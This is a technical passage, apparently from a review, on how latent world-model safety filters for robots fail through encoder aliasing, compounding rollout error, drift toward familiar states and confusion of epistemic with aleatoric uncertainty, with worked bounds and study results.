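The bottle is an extreme case of a general problem called aliasing, in which an encoder gives different situations the same latent state. Suppose two physical situations, x₁ and x₂, both produce the latent state z. The margin function returns ℓ(z) for both. For any action a, the dynamics predict the same next state f(z, a), and the critic assigns it the same value V(f(z, a)). The filter therefore makes the same decision in both. If a is safe in x₁ but leads to failure in x₂, that decision is wrong in one of them. A better classifier or critic would not help, because it would still depend only on z.

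Watching the latent state over time may help distinguish situations that look alike at first, but *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) shows that this can fail completely. In one of its examples, a cart balances a pole on a track, and the encoder keeps the pole's angle and rotation speed but drops the cart's position and speed. The pole's motion does not depend on where the cart is, so a latent model of the pole can be exact.

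They simulated two runs in which the pole started in the same position. The track ended 2 metres from the middle. In one run, the cart started at rest in the middle. In the other, it started 1.5 metres from the middle, moving outward at 0.5 metres per second. The first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8, yet the latent states and actions were identical in both runs. Between those times, a monitor that uses only latent states and actions could not have told which cart was still on the track. The latent prediction error was also the same in both runs.

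A lost quantity does not always do this much harm. Mootz and colleagues measure the harm with the fiber defect, where the fiber of z is the set of physical states that share it. If h(x) is the true safety of a state and x_z is a reference state on the fiber, the defect is:

D(z) = sup over reachable x in the fiber of [h(x_z) − h(x)]

The defect is the furthest that true safety can drop below the reference while the latent state stays the same. In one example, the latent safety score is 0.5 and the defect is 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.1. When the hidden quantity tends to settle by itself, the defect stays finite and a designer can allow for it with a larger safety margin. When the quantity is invisible, grows without limit and keeps reducing safety as it grows, no finite margin is enough.

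Mootz and colleagues also trained 60 small encoders on the cart and pole. For half of them, an extra training term required the cart's position to be recoverable from the latent state. This cut the median estimated defect from 0.803 to 0.032, or from about 1.6 metres of track to 6 centimetres. The latent model's error was slightly larger on average with the extra term, so a small model error is weak evidence that the encoder kept the information safety depends on. The encoders had an easy task, because they received the true physical state instead of images. The cart also stayed on the track with all but one of the 60, so the extra term improved what a designer could guarantee but made little difference to how the carts behaved.

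### Measuring the caution that an encoder forces on a filter

Computing the fiber defect requires the true state and a known safety function, and neither is available for a robot that handles candy bags. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a November 2026 study from the same group, replaces the defect with a measure called the overlap, which is computed from labeled recordings. The study groups similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

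Suppose that 100 safe transitions fall into three cells. The first holds 50 of them and no unsafe transitions, the second holds 30 and one unsafe transition, and the third holds 20 and ten unsafe ones. The overlap is 50%, because half of the safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one. A filter that makes one decision per cell and lets no unsafe transitions through must refuse both mixed cells, and therefore at least half of the safe transitions.

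The researchers tested three encoder designs in a simulated maze, where a planner steered a ball toward a goal and a block stood in a random place. The camera images showed the block, but the readings of the ball's position and speed did not. They set each filter's threshold to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other.

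| Where the safety labels enter | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block collisions accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the frozen world model | 96–97% | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model's training loss | 94–96% | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

"Block collisions accepted" is the share of unsafe actions that the filter let through, among those that were unsafe only because of the block.

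The world model's encoder kept almost no information about the block. Lack of data does not explain this, because all 3,000 recorded episodes contained a block. The world model learned to predict its next latent state and to infer the ball's actions from successive latent states, and it could evidently do both without representing the block. This is a clear exception to Hansen and Wang's view that hallucination is caused mainly by gaps in data coverage.

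The 2% limit also hid the problem because it covers all unsafe actions together. The filter on the frozen world model met the limit while accepting 15% of the actions that the block made unsafe.

With the filter that used a separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. The share of episodes ending against a wall fell from 37% to 6%, and the share ending against the block fell from 11% to 1%. The other two filters reduced wall contacts to 1% or less, but they stopped the planner short of the goal in more than 60% of the episodes where it could have reached it.

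The exact overlap depends on cell size. Doubling the number of cells reduced it to 37% for the separate encoder and to about 80% or more for the other two, so the separate encoder was still clearly better. All of these results come from one maze and one world model.

### Hazards that the cameras cannot show

A second encoder can recover information the first one dropped only if the observations contain it. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied cases where the observations lack that information. They distinguish an estimation gap, where the observation does not show whether the robot is failing now, from a prediction gap, where a failure is obvious once it happens but the observations give too little warning.

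In the estimation-gap experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 °C. A filter with color and thermal cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while a filter with only a color camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials. The color-only filter often intervened early enough, but its safety policy then left the pan in place. Its world model had not learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, and in one recorded lift it wrongly predicted a failure.

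Kim and colleagues propose a test that can reveal such a gap before deployment. It estimates the fraction of uncertainty about the safety label that an observation removes. Color images of the wax scored 0.22 and thermal images 0.80. Classification accuracy showed a much smaller difference, at 87% and 97%.

They also found a partial remedy that needs no thermal camera on the finished robot. During training, the world model received color images but had to reconstruct the thermal images as well. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Because color images contain little information about temperature, the filter intervened earlier than the one with a thermal camera, and at more variable temperatures.

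The prediction gap arose because the bottle was opaque and could be either empty or full of rice. With color images alone, the world model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. When the model also used a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials. More color recordings would not remove the ambiguity, because full and empty bottles look the same from outside.

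Kim and colleagues responded by lowering the predicted risk at which the robot refuses to pour. Both versions then poured from a full bottle in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the color-only version refused 82% of the time and the version with touch refused 40% of the time. The color-only filter could become safer only by refusing most pours, including harmless ones, as a filter must when safe and unsafe transitions share a cell.

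### Comparing the remedies

Encoders pre-trained on large image collections handle new scenes better in Hansen and Wang's reconstruction test, but safety filters that use them can still perform poorly. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* compared five such encoders in simulation. On a Dubins car task, an unfiltered controller averaged 8.2 time steps in collision per episode. Filters that used the pre-trained encoders unchanged averaged between 5.0 and 9.8, so some were worse than no filter.

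Finetuning the encoder together with the safety value function worked much better. The best filter on the car task improved from 5.0 to 0.6, and violations fell for 16 of the 18 combinations of encoder and task. But finetuning also made many filters too cautious. In a driving task where the unfiltered policy always reached its goal, the policy with the best all-round encoder's filter reached it in 44% of episodes before finetuning and 26% after. Finetuning also changes what the latent state represents, so the world model's dynamics no longer apply unless they are retrained. One encoder scored among the best at recognizing failures but never produced the safest filter.

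Adding safety labels to the world model's loss helped little in the maze, though it has the advantage of letting the planner and the filter share a latent state. The study reports only one training run with one weight on the labels, so a heavier weight might do better.

The separate safety encoder has the strongest results so far for separating known hazards from safe situations, and it leaves the planner's world model unchanged. But it learns from labeled failures, so nothing trains it to preserve information about an object that has never caused one. It may discard the glass bottle as easily as the original encoder did. A broadly pre-trained encoder is a more promising starting point for unfamiliar objects, but none of these filter studies tested one on objects missing from its training data.

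*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in the dynamics model. Only some actions are safe near an obstacle, so recordings without failures contain few different actions there. A model trained on these recordings learns to predict almost the same next state whatever the robot does, so it predicts a familiar state even after a dangerous action.

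Suppose changing a familiar action by a distance d moves the true next latent state by at least m·d, while the model's prediction moves by at most L·d. If the model's error for the familiar action is ε, its error for the new one is at least (m − L)d − ε. With m = 1, L = 0.2, d = 0.5 and ε = 0.05, the prediction moves by no more than 0.1 but is wrong by at least 0.35, so a detector that uses only the predicted state may miss the error.

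Sensitivity shaping adds a penalty during training wherever the model has plenty of data but responds too weakly to the action:

penalty = max(0, g − ‖∂F/∂a‖²)

Here F is the predicted next latent state, ∂F/∂a describes how F changes with the action, and g is the smallest response that avoids a penalty. In 200 simulated drives with random steering, a filter based on the distance to known latent states kept the car safe 60% of the time with ordinary dynamics and 80% with the penalty. A filter using a density-based score kept it safe 91% and 96% of the time, respectively. On a real robot, the density-based filter improved from 90% to 100% over 50 trials.

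The penalty makes the model respond more strongly to actions but doesn't guarantee correct predictions. Yu and colleagues also say that it isn't meant to handle changes in the observations. If the encoder leaves the bottle out of the latent state, the more responsive model still predicts from a state with no bottle on the floor.

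## How prediction errors build up over long imagined rollouts

A world model makes small errors even where it has plenty of data. An imagined rollout feeds each prediction back into the model, so earlier errors carry forward and each step adds new ones. The filter's critic then learns from these flawed rollouts.

### A bound on the accumulated error

Suppose that a robot takes a fixed sequence of actions. Let zₖ be the latent state that describes the real situation after k steps, and let ẑₖ be the one the model imagines, with both sequences starting from the same state. The standard bound on the gap between them needs two assumptions:

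- From the same latent state and action, the model's prediction is never more than e away from the real next latent state.
- Two latent states a distance d apart lead, under the same action, to predictions at most L·d apart. L is called the model's Lipschitz constant.

Write dₖ for the distance between ẑₖ and zₖ, and consider what the model would predict from the real state zₖ. That prediction is within L·dₖ of the next imagined state and within e of the next real state. The gap after one more step is therefore at most the sum of the two:

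dₖ₊₁ ≤ L·dₖ + e

The gap starts at zero, so it is at most e after one step, e + Le after two, and e + Le + L²e after three. Adding up this series gives the bound after H steps:

d_H ≤ e(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1)

When L is exactly 1, the bound is simply H·e. The table shows its value for e = 0.01.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
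| 20 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 1.87 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.64 | 11.82 |

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) describes the same three regimes. The error stays controlled when L is below 1, grows at most linearly when L equals 1, and can grow geometrically when L is above 1. At 30 steps, raising L from 1.1 to 1.2 increases the accumulated error more than doubling the one-step error does.

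In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) proved a version that also covers random dynamics, where L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the real system's. They also showed that the bound is tight for deterministic linear models, so improving it requires further assumptions.

For a safety filter, the weakest assumption is that e is small everywhere. When the imagined Dubins car jumped out of the rectangle, a single step produced a large error. With L = 1.1, an error of 0.5 can grow to 1.30 over the next ten steps, even if those steps add no new error.

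One response to compounding errors is to stop feeding the model its own predictions. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (Song, Wang and Li, 2026) trains a model that takes a sequence of actions and predicts all the resulting latent states in one pass. This removes the recursion, though the later states can still be wrong. The method was tested on simulated humanoids and a real four-legged robot walking on two legs, not on a safety filter.

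### From latent error to safety margin

An error in the latent state affects the filter only if it changes the margin. If the margin function changes by at most L_ℓ per unit of latent distance, the imagined margin after H steps is off by at most L_ℓ·d_H. The lowest margin along the path is off by at most the same amount, because the minimum cannot shift by more than the largest shift at any single step.

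With L_ℓ = 1, e = 0.01 and L = 1.1, an imagined margin of 0.5 at step 20 could correspond to a real margin of −0.07, which is a failure. At 30 steps, the lowest imagined margin would have to exceed 1.64 to rule out a failure. Latent filters usually keep the margin between −1 and 1, so no 30-step rollout could pass.

These numbers depend on the scale of the latent space, which has no natural unit. An error of 0.01 is small only if safe and failed states are much further apart than that. A steep margin function amplifies these errors. If the margin changes by 5 per unit of distance near the failure boundary, the deviation of 0.06 that is possible after only five steps could shift the margin by 0.3.

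A filter can avoid this growth by checking a safety condition one step at a time, starting from a freshly observed state. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that such a condition, called a barrier function, keeps the real system safe if the one-step error is low enough. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* summarizes the result as requiring the filter to keep a margin from the unsafe set proportional to that error. This error is the largest anywhere in the region where the robot operates, so it can't be measured from recordings that leave out part of the region.

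### Two routes into the safety backup

Seo and colleagues start each imagined rollout from a latent state encoded from a random point in the training recordings and stop it after at most 20 steps for the Dubins car and 30 for the robot arm. They store each imagined transition in a memory and repeatedly draw transitions from it to update the critic. Each update, called a backup, applies the discounted safety Bellman equation, which weights the next state's value V(z′) by γ.

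Model error affects V(z′) in two ways. The next state z′ is imagined, so V may be evaluated at the wrong state. V(z′) is also the critic's own earlier estimate, learned from other imagined transitions. This reuse of estimates is called bootstrapping in reinforcement learning.

Each critic update uses only one transition, so the deviation over a whole rollout doesn't enter the target directly. An imagined state 20 steps deep can still produce a correct update for that state, even if the real robot would have ended up elsewhere. Depth still does harm, because it takes the critic to states where the one-step error may be larger and can lead rollouts away from the dangerous states that matter most for its training.

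A bound on the learned value follows from the two routes. Let Δ be the largest difference between the value function for the model's dynamics and the one for the real dynamics, assuming that the critic solves the equation perfectly. The margin is the same in both, and neither the minimum nor the maximum can enlarge a difference. The difference at any state is therefore at most γ times the sum of two terms:

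- L_V·e, from evaluating the value at an imagined state up to e away from the real one, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of the true value function;
- Δ, from the error already present in the bootstrapped value.

This gives Δ ≤ γ(L_V·e + Δ), and solving for Δ gives the fixed-point bound:

Δ ≤ γ·L_V·e/(1 − γ)

### Why the bound fails at practical discount factors

Seo and colleagues set γ to 0.9999 for the car. For the arm, they raised it from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training. The table shows the bound with e = 0.01 and L_V = 1.

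| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value error |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.9999 | about 100 |

If margins lie between −1 and 1, safety values do too, so two safety values can differ by at most 2. A bound of 100 therefore gives no information about the filter. The one-step error would have to be about 0.00001 to bring the bound below a switching threshold of 0.1.

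Even L_V = 1 may be too generous. Nakamura and colleagues proved that the value function's Lipschitz constant is at most

L_ℓ · max{ 1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL) }

provided that γL is below 1. With L = 1.1, this condition fails once γ reaches about 0.91, and the theorem then gives no limit on L_V. At γ = 0.9, it allows L_V to be ten times L_ℓ, which would raise the bound in the table from 0.09 to 0.9 for a margin function with L_ℓ = 1.

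The bound is so loose because it allows the error at every step to change the value in the same direction over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or 10,000 steps. For the car, that is more than eight minutes of driving, while an imagined rollout lasts one second. A safety value depends on the lowest margin rather than a sum, so its errors don't necessarily add up. If L is 0.9 and e is 0.01, the imagined path is never more than 0.1 from the real one. The undiscounted safety value is then off by at most 0.1·L_ℓ at any horizon. If L is above 1, this argument doesn't give a limit that holds at every horizon.

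Stopping rollouts after 20 or 30 steps keeps the imagined states close to recorded ones, but it doesn't shorten the horizon of the safety value. The critic can learn about a failure 100 steps away only through a chain of bootstrapped values from many separate rollouts. *Towards Safe World Models* similarly argues that, in planning, a useful short rollout doesn't show that a long-term safety condition holds, because consequences beyond the reliable horizon still affect the decision.

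Longer rollouts do not clearly help either. In *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) trained a DreamerV3 policy for a simulated two-legged walker with 64-step imagined rollouts. The policy reached a reward of about 400, compared with about 955 with the standard 15 steps, and training was unstable throughout. They do not claim that the model's errors caused the drop, because long-horizon training is sensitive to several other factors.

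### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

The bounds limit the size of the error but not its direction. *Biased Dreams* found that rollouts in an RSSM can drift toward states that resemble the training data. This is the reverse of the usual account, given in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), in which small errors accumulate and push imagined trajectories away from the training data. A safety filter that flags unfamiliar states could catch drift away from the data, but it might miss drift toward it.

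Berger and colleagues used four simulated control tasks: swinging a pole upright on a cart, running with a cheetah-like robot, hopping with a one-legged robot and running with a two-legged robot. For each task, they trained five models from different random seeds, each for a million environment steps. They tested two versions of the RSSM, one whose random part is Gaussian and one whose random part is categorical, like DreamerV3's. The two versions behaved similarly.

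Alongside each model, they trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state, much as UNISafe does. They chose starting states from those each trained model had visited, taking the ten with the lowest ensemble disagreement as familiar and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar. They then ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps from each starting state.

The true error is hard to measure in such a test because a latent state has no direct physical meaning. Berger and colleagues added a decoder that converts latent states into body positions. They replayed each rollout's actions in the simulator from the same start and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the simulator's. For comparison, they also made predictions that each started from a latent state corrected by an observation.

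From familiar starts, the position error grew throughout the imagined rollouts while disagreement stayed low. From unfamiliar starts, disagreement started high but quickly fell to the same level as in the familiar case, while the position error kept growing. Predictions made from corrected states stayed accurate after familiar starts and improved after unfamiliar ones as observations came in. These predictions used the same decoder as the imagined rollouts, so a poor decoder cannot explain the growing error.

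Choosing the starts with the highest disagreement makes disagreement likely to fall later in almost any model. That doesn't explain the results from familiar starts, where the error grew even though disagreement didn't start at a peak.

To see where the rollouts went, Berger and colleagues projected the latent states onto two dimensions and plotted the typical direction of movement at each point. A rollout from an unfamiliar start moved to where most familiar trajectories run and then followed them. The researchers call this pull toward well-covered regions of latent space attractor behavior.

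An invented example shows how this can make an ensemble's disagreement misleading. Suppose the latent space is a line, the training data lie near 0, and the real system stays at 1. The model moves each prediction 10% of the way toward 0. After 20 steps, the imagined state is at 0.12 and the error is 0.88. If the ensemble disagrees more at greater distances from the data, its disagreement will be lowest when the error is largest. A low L is reassuring only if the one-step error is also small. This model has L = 0.9 and a one-step error of 0.1, so the basic bound is 0.88, exactly equal to the actual error.

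Berger and colleagues also found that imagined rollouts consistently overestimated rewards, whereas predictions from corrected states were accurate. They used 1,000 random starts from each trained model and compared the rewards along the imagined rollouts with those the simulator gave for the same actions. A likely reason for the overestimates is that a trained policy spends most of its time doing well, so the regions that attract rollouts also have high rewards.

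### How models of physical state fail differently

Berger and colleagues compared the RSSM with an ensemble model that predicts physical quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of latent states. The ensemble's predictions became unstable when a rollout began in an unfamiliar state. Its error and uncertainty were both high, so the disagreement among its members was a useful warning.

Many methods that use ensembles to limit reliance on a model were first developed for models of physical state. *Biased Dreams* is evidence that their success doesn't automatically carry over to latent states. Disagreement among ensemble members still indicates whether the next transition resembles the training data, but it doesn't reliably measure how far a long rollout has already departed from reality.

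A filter that treats uncertain transitions as failures, as UNISafe does, gives some protection against this drift, because the minimum in the safety Bellman equation preserves the low margin of a flagged transition even if every later step looks familiar. The filter gives no protection when the error builds up without any step crossing the uncertainty threshold, which could happen in rollouts that start from familiar states.

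*Biased Dreams* did not test a safety filter. Its plots of the attractors are qualitative and show selected rollouts from the best run for each task. The comparison with a physical-state model is also visual, and it used a different implementation of the running cheetah. The study did not explain the mechanism formally. If the architecture causes the drift, as Berger and colleagues suspect, better uncertainty estimates alone would not remove it.

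### Other tests of long rollouts

The walker study by Schäfer and colleagues gives separate evidence that imagined motion can stay the same when reality changes. They tested a released DreamerV3 model at 13 levels of friction on the simulated floor. As the floor became slippery, the walker's gait collapsed and its real reward fell from about 650 to about 200. At each level, they gave the model the first five observations and let it imagine the next 64 steps.

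They then measured how far each predicted step departed from motion at constant speed. In the simulator, this measure rose as friction fell, but in the imagined rollouts it stayed flat, so the rollouts showed no sign of the slippery floor's effect. The result held when they retrained the policy on varied friction.

The model may still be able to represent friction. Five observations cover less than one stride and may contain little evidence of slipping. The test also covered only one body and one model family. But a filter whose world model behaved this way would evaluate actions on ice as though the robot were on a normal floor.

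Errors over long rollouts can also be pessimistic. In a driving study, *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) replayed the same actions in the real environment and in the world model, and the reward error increased with rollout depth. The model assigned too much probability to very negative rewards, so it overestimated collisions and departures from the road. A filter with this bias would intervene too often. The direction of the drift probably depends on the training data's coverage and the architecture, so a designer would have to measure it for each model.

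### Carrying doubt along the rollout

Disagreement measured at one step doesn't account for earlier steps, so it can fall even when the rollout depends on an earlier doubtful prediction. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a model that gives each imagined transition a trust score between 0 and 1, based on how much evidence the training data provide for that combination of state and action. The trust in a later state is the product of all the scores leading to it, so a doubtful prediction lowers trust in every later state.

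If every transition has a trust of 0.95, the product is 0.36 after 20 steps and 0.21 after 30. A single transition with a trust of 0.3 keeps the product at or below 0.3 for the rest of the rollout, even if the later states look familiar. Ordinary disagreement lacked this property in *Biased Dreams*.

During training, the product sets the weight of the imagined future, and the critic's estimate makes up the rest. In a navigation test, acting on trust reduced the steps needed to reach the goal from 362 to 190. In another test, the doubt signal gave a warning before all 20 falls, while the entropy of the model's predictions gave none.

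Wen and colleagues also prove that low trust reduces the effect of later model errors on the estimated return. Their bound assumes that the critic is correct, so it leaves out errors in bootstrapped values. It also applies to sums of rewards, whereas a safety filter would need a bound for the lowest margin along a path. The method works only if the model's uncertainty is high at the transition where the rollout first goes wrong. Slow drift through transitions that all look well supported would reduce the product very little.

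### Detecting, locating and correcting latent errors

Another approach is to examine and repair the predicted latent states themselves. MEND, by Alrasheed and colleagues, uses one additional network to detect an error, locate it in the image and correct it, without retraining the world model.

The network trains only on real transitions. It receives the current latent state and a copy of the next one with random noise added, and it learns the direction from the noisy copy back toward plausible next states. When applied to the world model's prediction, it outputs one vector for each image patch. The vectors' combined length indicates how implausible the prediction is, and the longest vectors show which patches are probably wrong. Moving the prediction a small distance along the vectors makes it more plausible.

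Alrasheed and colleagues tested this on two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze. The world model represents each image as 196 patches with 384 numbers each. They counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median.

| Measure | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting wrong predictions (AUROC, chance is 0.50) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| The same with a simple Gaussian density model | 0.65 | 0.63 |
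| Locating wrong patches (area under the precision–recall curve, chance is 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Error removed by a single-step correction | 6.4% | 3.0% |

Errors were harder to detect in PointMaze but easier to locate, because the agent takes up only a small part of the picture and most of the error is there. Errors also become more concentrated as a rollout continues. The most suspicious fifth of the patches contained about a third of the error after one step, but more than 80% deep into a rollout. Accuracy in locating errors barely changed with depth, although the total error more than doubled.

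Correction worked less well. It improved more than 98% of single-step predictions, but only slightly. A single correction at the start of a rollout soon lost its effect, so Alrasheed and colleagues repeated it at every step. On Wall, this reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step, 5.6% at the fifth and 3.5% at the ninth. It did not slow the growth of the error, which rose from 1.77 to 2.83 between the first and ninth steps without correction and from 1.63 to 2.73 with it.

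Physical knowledge can also be used to correct rollouts. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) finds a quantity in the latent state that should stay constant. It stays nearly constant while observations guide the model but drifts once the model predicts without them. Adjusting the latent state at every imagined step to bring this quantity back toward its original value reduced image errors over 50 steps, again without retraining. The method applies only to systems that conserve something, which excludes many tasks in which a robot pushes, lifts or brakes.

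A more basic limit of MEND's correction is that it can move an implausible state toward a plausible one but cannot identify which of several plausible states would really occur. If the model predicts a car to the left of an obstacle when it would really be on the right, and both positions are reachable, MEND will not correct the error.

Detection has the same weakness. MEND's best detector does not take the action as an input, and adding it did not improve detection. A detector designed to infer the action from the two latent states did no better than chance, because even wrong predictions were usually consistent with the action given to the world model. MEND therefore cannot reliably detect a prediction that would have been correct for a different action, which is one of the two kinds of hallucination it defines.

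Alrasheed and colleagues state that MEND assumes errors move predictions away from plausible states. The drift in *Biased Dreams* is toward familiar states, so MEND may miss it, although nobody has tested MEND on those rollouts. Alrasheed and colleagues also did not test whether the corrected latent states help a planner or safety filter make better decisions.

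## Telling model ignorance apart from randomness

Suppose a robot arm pushes a block on a narrow ledge, and the block slips left or right depending on differences too small for the cameras to show. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so it remains even after a thousand recordings.

If the arm instead pushes the block from a side that no recording shows, the uncertainty is epistemic, and a few recordings of such pushes might remove it.

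UNISafe treats transitions with high epistemic uncertainty as failures, so it needs a score that is high for the unseen push and low for the slippery block. If the score were also high for the slippery block, the filter would reject that push even where both outcomes are harmless, and more data would not lower the score. If the score were low for the unseen push, the filter would rely on the model's prediction of the outcome, and predictions for unseen actions tend to be optimistic.

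### Why randomness needs a separate safeguard

Randomness can also cause failures. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may serve the egg intact or flip it over, depending on hidden factors such as the amount of oil on the spatula.

When the dynamics are random, earlier latent filters score an action by the expected safety value of the next state. Suppose an action leads equally often to a state with value 0.8 and to one with value −0.4. The average is 0.2, which is above a threshold of 0.1, so the filter allows the action even though it makes failure unavoidable half the time.

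Seo and Bajcsy measured the effect with a "naughty" Dubins car, whose steering command randomly changes sign, so that a left turn may become a right turn. Their world model was trained on 4,000 drives with random steering, so it saw plenty of examples of both outcomes. A filter that averaged over outcomes labeled 13% of the states that are unsafe in the worst case as safe. Their own method, LUCID, searches for the worst plausible next state and scores the action by that state, and it mislabeled 4.6% of the unsafe states. In 1,000 test drives, half of them chosen because they fail under the worst disturbance, the failure rate was 11.4% with averaging and 3.8% with LUCID.

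A search for the worst case can also find hallucinations, so LUCID uses a novelty detector to exclude latent states unlike the training data. The detector reduced the share of the naughty car's safe states that LUCID labeled unsafe from 38% to 4%. For a car that random disturbances pushed off course, the share fell from 76% to 2%. A filter that accounts for randomness by considering the worst case therefore still has to recognize which imagined outcomes the model has no basis for.

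UNISafe protects only against ignorance. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it averages over random outcomes, and they suggest worst-case methods as an extension.

What counts as random also depends on what the robot can observe. In another of Seo and Bajcsy's simulations, an arm tilts one block so that a second slides from it onto a third. They fixed the mass and friction, so the same starting state and actions always gave the same result. For one of the two task policies, failures still fell from 39% with averaging to 18% with LUCID. They attribute the remaining uncertainty to small differences in angle and position that are hard to see in the images, and to the model's own approximation errors. These small differences are aleatoric for a robot with those cameras, while the approximation errors are closer to ignorance. The test does not show how much of the improvement came from each.

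### Splitting the total uncertainty

The usual way to separate the two kinds is to train several models on the same data and compare their forecasts. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set out the method using entropy, which measures how spread out a forecast is. The entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when two outcomes are equally likely. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the forecast that results from averaging all the members' forecasts. It splits into two parts:

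entropy of the averaged forecast = average entropy of the members' forecasts + disagreement

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty, because each member can be unsure even when all of them make the same forecast. The second estimates epistemic uncertainty and is known in information theory as the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member, or how much one would learn about the outcome by knowing which member is right. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes this split as standard in several areas, including the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

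The table applies it to invented forecasts for the block, from an ensemble with an even number of members.

| Situation | Members' forecasts | Total | Average within members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable push | All say 99% left | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Slippery push, well recorded | All say 50% left, 50% right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Push that no recording shows | Half say 99% left, half say 99% right | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

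The averaged forecast is 50% left and 50% right in both of the last two rows, so any score computed from that forecast alone is the same for both.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the split on a small simulated system with complicated random motion, using 7,500 recorded transitions. The estimated epistemic uncertainty was highest in one corner of the state space, although another corner had the least data. The dynamics were harder to learn in the high-uncertainty corner because crossing the boundary there sent the system back to the other side. Disagreement can therefore reflect how much data a region needs as well as how much it has. Using disagreement to choose which new data to collect improved the model's predictions more than using total uncertainty.

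The equation does not separate ignorance from randomness cleanly. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) identifies several inconsistencies in the two measures and questions whether total uncertainty should be a simple sum. In the last row of the table, for example, the members predict almost no randomness, but they were never trained on the push, so they have no basis for that estimate either.

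Aleatoric and epistemic estimates also tend to rise and fall together in practice. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, cite a benchmark in which the rank correlation between the two often exceeded 0.94 for several modern methods. With correlations that high, a filter would rank transitions in almost the same order whichever estimate it used.

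Another approach is to hold the noise constant. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that draws one noise sample at each imagined step and measures how uncertain the next state remains given that sample. The remaining uncertainty is epistemic. Like UNISafe, this filter treats leaving the region where uncertainty is low enough as a failure.

### The UNISafe ensemble

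Seo and colleagues use an ensemble of small networks that runs beside the world model. They first train the world model and freeze it, then use its encoder to convert the training recordings into transitions, each consisting of a latent state, an action and the next latent state. Every member of the ensemble learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The ensemble has ten members for the Dubins car and five for the robot arm, and each member has five fully connected layers.

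A member's prediction is a Gaussian distribution, given by a mean μ and a separate variance for each latent dimension. With Σ for the matrix that holds these variances and z′ for the real next latent state, the training loss for one transition is:

(μ − z′)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z′) + log det Σ

The first term penalizes a wrong mean, but less when the predicted variance is large. The second term penalizes large variances, so a member can't keep its loss low by always predicting a large one. The loss is lowest when the predicted mean and variance match those of the real outcomes. If the slippery block ends up at −1 or +1 equally often, each member should learn a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

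The members start from different random weights. Training brings their predictions together on transitions that the recordings cover well. It doesn't push them to agree where there are no recordings, so their different starting weights usually lead to different predictions there. Neural networks tend to behave this way, but it isn't guaranteed, and members with the same design may all make the same mistake.

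### Why the ensemble is separate from the world model

A more direct approach would be to train several RSSMs and compare their predictions. Seo and colleagues give four reasons for not doing so:

- An RSSM learns its latent states and its dynamics at the same time. The next latent state, which each member would have to predict, therefore keeps changing during training, and this can make training unstable.
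- The dynamics learn by matching the encoder's distribution, and the usual way of training ensembles assumes a regression problem with a fixed target. Some earlier methods work around this by training several transition models and picking one at random at each step. Seo and colleagues found that this gave weaker latent states and less reliable uncertainty estimates.
- The RSSM learns its random variables in order to sample useful next states. In their experiments, the variance it predicted was not a reliable measure of the real randomness, which is necessary for separating the two kinds of uncertainty.
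- World models are large and getting larger, so running several copies would be expensive. The small ensemble needs 2–4 gigabytes of graphics memory, and the system computes a latent state and its uncertainty in less than 0.1 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

Another problem with completely separate RSSMs is that each would learn its own latent space. The same situation would have different coordinates in each, so the distance between their predictions would be meaningless. UNISafe's ensemble avoids this by sharing one encoder.

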